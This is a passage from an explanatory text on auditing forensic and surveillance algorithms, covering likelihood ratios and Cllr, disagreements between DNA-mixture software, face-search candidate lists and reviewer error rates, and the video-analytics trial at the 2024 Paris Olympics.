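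One of the 13 edits by Zhu and colleagues made a woman appear male. Under their relation, a product passes if it scores 80 or more after this edit. Hancock and colleagues describe matches across apparent sex as surprising "errors" (their quotation marks). Similar behaviour would therefore count as a pass in the first test and against the product in the second. The edited picture comes from a photograph of the same woman, but a border officer comparing the two would probably stop her. The operator has to decide before the test begins whether a change of apparent sex is relevant, because running more searches can't settle this.

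## Auditing match strengths, candidate lists and behaviour alerts

Even without a correct answer for every output, an auditor can check many match strengths against pairs of known people, test reviewers on candidate lists for which she knows the correct answer, and count how often people agree on which behaviour deserves an alert.

### What a likelihood ratio compares

Forensic experts often state the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares two explanations of the same evidence:

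LR = P(evidence if same person) / P(evidence if different people).

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, a ratio below 1 supports the second, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

Suppose face-matching software gives pictures of a thief and a defendant a similarity score of 70. If 20% of comparisons between two pictures of the same person score about 70, and 0.1% of comparisons between random people do, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 200. But the thief is visibly a young white man, and if 1% of comparisons between different young white men score about 70, the LR is only 20. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the defendant with different groups of people.

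DNA evidence has the same feature. In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described a DNA mixture as 11.5 trillion times more likely if the defendant had contributed than if "another Caucasian" had. The ratio would be far smaller if the alternative were the defendant's brother, who shares much more of his DNA than a stranger does. In 2025, a federal court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter partly because six relatives had used it, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers.

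If 10,000 men could equally well have been the thief, an LR of 200 raises the probability that the defendant is the thief from 0.01% to about 2%. It doesn't mean that he is 200 times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

### Scoring many ratios at once

An auditor can collect pairs of pictures whose identities she knows and penalise ratios that point the wrong way. The usual penalty is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

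Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs].

A system that always answers LR = 1 pays log₂(2) = 1 for every pair, so its Cllr is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Lower is better, and a system that scores above 1 does more harm than one that gives no information. Here is an example with four pairs:

| Pair | Truth | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same person | 63 | log₂(64/63) = 0.02 |
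| 2 | Same person | 3 | log₂(4/3) = 0.42 |
| 3 | Different people | 1/15 | log₂(16/15) = 0.09 |
| 4 | Different people | 1/3 | log₂(4/3) = 0.42 |

The means are 0.22 and 0.25, so Cllr is about 0.24. If the system had given the fourth pair an LR of 63, the penalty for that pair would be log₂(64) = 6, and Cllr would rise to 1.63. That one confident error would make the system score worse than one that always gives an LR of 1, even though the other three ratios support the correct answer.

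Cllr falls when a system separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs well and when its LRs are on the right scale, which is called calibration. In a calibrated system, an LR of 10 occurs ten times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs, so on average at most one different-person pair in k can get an LR of k or more. The auditor can test this by running 100,000 different-person pairs, of which at most about 100 should get an LR of 1,000 or more. If 400 do, the system overstates the strength of its evidence.

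These tests need to include manipulated pictures, with a separate Cllr for each kind of attack. The denominator of the likelihood ratio (LR) describes how often ordinary strangers look this similar. An attacker who computes a change to raise the score makes high scores common among different people, so the LR will be far too large even if it was well calibrated on unmanipulated pictures.

Two well-calibrated systems can give different likelihood ratios (LRs) for the same pair of faces. A system that always gives an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated, because that value is equally common among same-person and different-person pairs. A system that examines only the eyes might give a pair an LR of 10, and one that examines the whole face might give it 1,000, yet both could be calibrated over thousands of pairs. The whole-face system is more useful on average, but no experiment on this one pair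 would show that 1,000 is the true value.

### One DNA sample and two programs

The best-documented example of this problem comes from software for DNA mixtures. A laboratory instrument produces a chart with peaks at certain places on the genome, and each peak may show a genetic variant that one of the contributors carries. If there is very little DNA, a low peak may instead be noise. The software calculates how probable the chart is with and without the suspect's DNA in the mixture. *When algorithms testify* (2026), an article on DNA analysis, stresses that the process isn't fully automatic, since an analyst oversees the important decisions.

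*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a criminal case in which two probabilistic genotyping programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same item. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA to the item. TrueAllele calculated that it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population.

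The programs agreed on the direction but differed in strength by a factor of at least 50,000, which can change a verdict. If jurors started with odds of 100 to 1 that the man had touched the item, STRmix's ratio would leave the odds at about 4 to 1 that he had, and TrueAllele's would leave them at 12,000 to 1 that he hadn't. The prosecutor dropped the more serious drug charge and the case ended in a plea, so no jury had to choose between the two results.

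Thompson attributed the gap to differences in modelling, in thresholds and in the estimated proportions of the mixture, and to what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. TrueAllele's developer disagreed. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in a *Commentary on* Thompson's paper, argue that the cause was the amount of data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks at 21 loci. STRmix used 24 peaks at 14 loci, because the laboratory discarded peaks below a height of 40 units. They reran STRmix at other thresholds:

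| Lowest peak height used | Peaks | STRmix ratio against contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

These reruns support the developer's explanation, since STRmix with a threshold of 10 came within a factor of four of TrueAllele's lowest figure. But they also support Thompson's wider argument that the result depends on contestable choices. Changing one setting changed a single program's result by a factor of about nine million. More data didn't always strengthen the result either. When the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, the ratio fell to about a sixth of its previous value.

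STRmix's developers defended their product in another *Commentary On* the case, by Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024). They agreed that more similar inputs give more similar outputs, but objected to Thompson's proposal to vary the threshold in casework because an analyst would then have several ratios and no good way to choose between them. They argued that the choice should depend on whether the extra peaks are reliable, never on the ratio they produce. This is right for the figure that goes to court, which the laboratory should calculate at a threshold fixed in advance. An auditor, however, needs to report how much the ratio varies across reasonable thresholds.

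The spread can even cross 1. In *New York v. Hillary*, STRmix included the defendant at a threshold of 50 and excluded him at 30, according to *When choosing DNA data changes the answer* (2024) by Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, a competitor of STRmix. Neither side in this dispute was disinterested, since Cybergenetics also carried out the reruns in the table and Thompson had worked for the prosecutor, according to Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023).

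The programs usually agree more closely than this. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally agreed on mixtures to within a factor of ten. The California sample was unusually difficult because it contained so little DNA. Laboratories sometimes also report a deliberately low figure to allow for uncertainty, but Kalafut, Taylor and colleagues concede in *Assessing Uncertainty in LR Assignments from DNA Evidence* (2023) that STRmix's lower bound is "often but not always conservative".

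### Reading the code and rerunning the software

Defence lawyers want to inspect the programs' source code. In a New Jersey case, *State v. Pickett*, Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) filed a brief arguing that nobody independent had reviewed TrueAllele's code, and that reviews of at least two competitors had found errors that could decide a case. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs in the case contained false statements about its product. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the code. In its opinion, available on Justia, the court noted that an earlier review of a breathalyser's code in New Jersey had revealed significant errors.

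The Third Circuit, however, accepted TrueAllele evidence in 2026 despite complaints about hidden code, according to FindLaw. It relied on dozens of validation studies and a very low false positive rate.

Code review and validation find different faults. A reviewer may discover that the program doesn't do what its manual describes, which validation tests could miss if the fault appears only in rare cases. But the California programs could have given different answers even if neither had bugs, because the dispute was about data and assumptions. A defence expert therefore also needs the raw data, the settings and a working copy of the exact version of the program to rerun the case. Thompson recommends testing the programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence.

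Such tests can't check very large ratios. Perlin and colleagues give TrueAllele's error rate for this exclusion as one in 222 million. A laboratory would need about 670 million tests without an error to support that rate by counting. The published rate comes from the program's own calculated distribution of ratios, so it can't be used to check the program independently.

Outsiders also need to see the tests laboratories have done. When NIST released a draft review in 2021, it warned that there was not enough public data to independently assess the reliability of methods for interpreting DNA mixtures. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), lists 20 published comparisons of DNA programs.

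### How far the lesson carries to faces

Facial comparison has a weaker empirical basis than DNA comparison. Geneticists can count how common each variant is in a population, and laboratories can mix the DNA of known people in known proportions. Faces can't be counted this way, and a similarity score depends on the camera, light and angle as well as the person. Most matching software gives only a raw score, so an expert who wants a likelihood ratio (LR) has to convert the score using pairs of pictures like those in the case. If she uses sharp passport photographs to interpret a blurred frame from a shop camera, the LR may be wrong by an unknown amount.

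An examiner chooses which frame to use, how to crop it and which pictures are too poor to compare, much as the DNA laboratory chose which peaks to keep. Suppose five usable frames of the thief give ratios of 8, 15, 22, 40 and 90. An expert who reports only the 90 has not falsified anything, but the court should know about the other four. The auditor should fix the rule for choosing frames before anyone sees a ratio, then report the result for every frame that meets it.

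Face systems probably wouldn't produce a gap as large as the one in California. A calibrated face system would need millions of test pairs to justify ratios in the millions, so two honest experts are more likely to disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 200.

### Why a candidate list always has someone on it

An investigative search ranks the pictures in the database by score and returns the first L. The right person appears on the list if

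rank ≤ L and score ≥ T.

Investigators often set the threshold T to zero because a poor picture of the thief may give a low score. The rule then depends on rank alone, so every search returns L candidates. If the thief isn't in the database, these are the L strangers who look most like him, so the FPIR is 100% by design.

Suppose the thief is in the database in 40 of 100 searches, and the software ranks him first in 36 of those 40. A supplier can correctly advertise that its product puts the right person first 90% of the time. In the other 64 searches, an innocent person ranks first. An auditor should therefore report results separately for searches where the thief is in the database and searches where he is not, and estimate how common each is in practice.

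When the database is large, even a high score can belong to a stranger. With perfect calibration, up to one stranger in 1,000 can still have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more. A database of a million people could therefore contain up to 1,000 such strangers, and the search is designed to return people with high scores.

An edited probe image can change which strangers appear on the candidate list. Suppose that about 500 people in this database score above 50 against the original picture, 50 score above 55 and five score above 60. An innocent man with a score of 50 ranks about 500th, so no examiner will see him. If someone replaces the thief's mouth with one that happens to resemble this man's, and his score rises to 60 while most others stay where they are, he moves to about fifth place. An increase of only a fifth moves him past hundreds of people because scores in the middle of the ranking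 are so close together.

To measure this, an auditor can use the edit records discussed earlier to search with the original and each edited version, recording every candidate's rank and score in each search. She should also apply the same edits to photographs of volunteers who aren't in the database. If an edit often raises a stranger's score to a level that examiners find convincing, the police should stop using it, even if it makes the picture clearer.

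### Reviewers and the right face

Police forces rely on human reviewers to reject the wrong candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people do this with lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photographs. Participants had to decide whether the person in a new photograph was on the list and, if so, which picture showed that person.

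Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Australian passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did about 20 percentage points better. Practice alone therefore seems to help very little, perhaps because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

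The software has improved a great deal since 2015. This helps reviewers because the right person is more often at the top of the list, but it also makes their task harder because the wrong candidates look more like him. The passport photographs in the experiment were also better than most pictures from a street camera. These error rates are a reason to test the reviewers in each police force, and shouldn't replace that test.

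Invented results for the 100 searches above show why both kinds of list matter. The software puts the thief somewhere on the list in 38 searches.

| Reviewer's choice | Thief on the list (38) | Thief not on the list (62) |
|---|---|---|
| The thief | 19 | – |
| Somebody else | 6 | 12 |
| Nobody | 13 | 50 |

The reviewers correctly reject about four in five lists without the thief, but 18 of the 37 names they pass to detectives are wrong. If the auditor had tested the reviewers only on lists that contained the thief, she would have found 6 wrong names among 25 and concluded that about three in four of the names they pass are right.

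In a real test, she would mix such cases into the reviewers' normal work, using some lists that include the right person and some that don't. Half of the reviewers could see the candidates in order of score, and the other half could see them in random order without scores. If the first group picks the top-scoring candidate more often than the second group when he is innocent, the ranking is influencing their judgement, and anyone who can manipulate the ranking can influence their judgement too.

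### Behaviour alerts at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 let the police and transport operators test software that analyses surveillance video for certain events, such as a person entering a closed area or a bag left unattended. The software did not identify anyone. It ran at large events before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. The official evaluation is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

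The main users were the Paris police, the RATP (which runs the Paris metro), the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes. The table gives some of their results. "Relevant" alerts are true ones that the operator also considered useful.

| Operator and event | Category | Alerts | False | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 12% | 1 |
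| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 78% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 10% | Not given |
| Police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 43% | Not given |

The software detected intrusions and dense crowds fairly well, but abandoned objects badly. It mistook benches, puddles, reflections and sometimes people sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage. The committee judged the results very unsatisfactory for fires and for people who had fallen to the ground. The software mistook illuminated signs and flashing lights on vehicles for fires.

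A true alert is not always useful. Of the SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 102 were true, but 81 of those were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. Precision is therefore 38% if any unattended object counts, and 8% if only relevant ones do. The committee distinguishes technical false positives, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly reports something nobody needs to know about.

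Each operator set its own criteria for relevance. The SNCF dismissed objects whose contents were visible, such as a bucket, and kept those that could hide something. The Paris police counted 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts (13%) as useful because the control room took some action. The RATP's figure was 14 of 2,085 (0.7%). This large gap may reflect different definitions of a useful alert rather than a difference in performance.

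In Cannes, only one alert led officers to check something on the spot. It was a weapon alert at the Christmas market, set off by a blunt decorative sword that someone had won at a fairground stall. The alert category was firearms, so a strict scorer would count this as a false alert, but the town listed it among its improved results.

### Missed events and convenient settings

These figures mostly show how many alerts were right and reveal very little about what the software missed. To count misses, staff would have had to watch the same video themselves, and operators rarely did so. The SNCF compared the alerts with its incident reports afterwards and found no missed event. But when it examined crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, it found that none of the cameras set up to detect density had a view of it.

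Settings also made some results look better. The RATP set the software to report crowd movements only above a high speed, and received no such alerts during the Olympics. The resulting lack of false alarms is not evidence that the software works. The SNCF reported 100% precision for crowd density, but this was based on only five alerts, so the true precision could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

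One of the SNCF's totals also seems to be wrong. It classed more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts as true. Given its results for objects and density, this means at least 685 of the Olympic intrusion alerts were true. But it reported only 660 true intrusion alerts across six events, which apparently include the Olympics. An auditor with the individual records could quickly resolve the discrepancy.

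The committee wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed area, and see whether the software reacted. These tests would have been cheap. If staff left suitcases at 40 random times and the software reported 28 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%.

The committee declined to recommend keeping or dropping the technology. In February 2025, a report by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, found the results too limited to justify either, though it saw several arguments for a longer trial. The legal basis expired at the end of March 2025. In April, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension that Parliament had added to a law on transport security, because the extension had too little to do with the original bill.

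The trial then returned in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and a rapporteur of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, discussed using the software at those Games. LFI, a left-wing party, proposed replacing the article on the trial with a complete ban. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, points out that neither the parliamentary reports nor the committee found that the software had contributed significantly to security in 2024. This is a fair reading, although the very large police presence left the software little to add. A test at ordinary events would be more informative than one at another Olympics.

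### When annotators disagree

Suppliers often hide disagreement about what is suspicious by letting one person label each clip or by keeping only the majority's answer. An auditor should have several people label every clip separately, without seeing the software's alerts, and publish all their answers.

Suppose two guards each label 200 clips:

| | Guard B: suspicious | Guard B: not suspicious |
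|---|---|---|
| Guard A: suspicious | 20 | 25 |
| Guard A: not suspicious | 15 | 140 |

They agree on 160 clips, or 80%. But most clips show nothing of interest, so two guards who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree on about 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Software that never raised an alert would agree with Guard B on 165 clips, or 82.5%, which is more often than Guard A does. Its supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that the software agrees with an expert more often than another expert does.

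Kappa summarises the guards' disagreement but doesn't show how it affects the software's results. To measure that, the auditor can count the software's alerts separately for clips that both guards flagged, clips that only one flagged and clips that neither flagged. For example, the software might raise an alert for 18 of the 20 clips in the first group, 24 of the 40 in the second and 7 of the 140 in the third.

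| If disputed clips count as | Share of alerts that are right | Share of suspicious clips found |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 42 of 49 (86%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Not suspicious | 18 of 49 (37%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

An honest report of the results includes the whole table. A supplier who quotes 86% from one row and 90% from the other is using two different definitions of "suspicious".

The auditor should include annotators from outside security work, because two guards with the same training may agree with each other and share the same prejudice. She should also compare how annotators label the same act when different people perform it. She can test the software in the same way, as with the metamorphic relations described earlier. If actors of different ages and ethnic backgrounds wait on the same platform for the same ten minutes, the alerts should not depend on who is waiting.

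### How people exploit a vague category

An outsider can exploit a vague alert category by triggering more alerts than staff can handle. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts and operators dealt with only 25,639, leaving almost a third unanswered, even though nobody was attacking the system. Someone who deliberately triggered harmless alerts could make the backlog worse. Staff usually respond by raising the threshold or learning to dismiss that kind of alert, which helps the attacker further. An audit should therefore stage events without telling the operators and measure how many they notice when false alerts are frequent.

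An insider has more options, and some require no change to the software. If nobody has defined "relevant", an operator can close an inconvenient alert as irrelevant, or follow someone he dislikes and later describe her behaviour as suspicious. A manager can raise a threshold before an evaluation to reduce false alerts, then lower it afterwards. Each decision may look defensible on its own.

A written definition with examples of what does and doesn't count makes decisions about alerts easier to challenge. People may disagree about borderline cases of "a bag with nobody within two metres for 60 seconds", but a second person can check the definition against the video. The operator should date each change to the definition and its settings, and the auditor should give a random sample of closed alerts to new reviewers who can't see the original decision. If the reviewers disagree with one operator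 far more often than with others, the auditor should look at whom that operator was watching and which alerts he or she closed.
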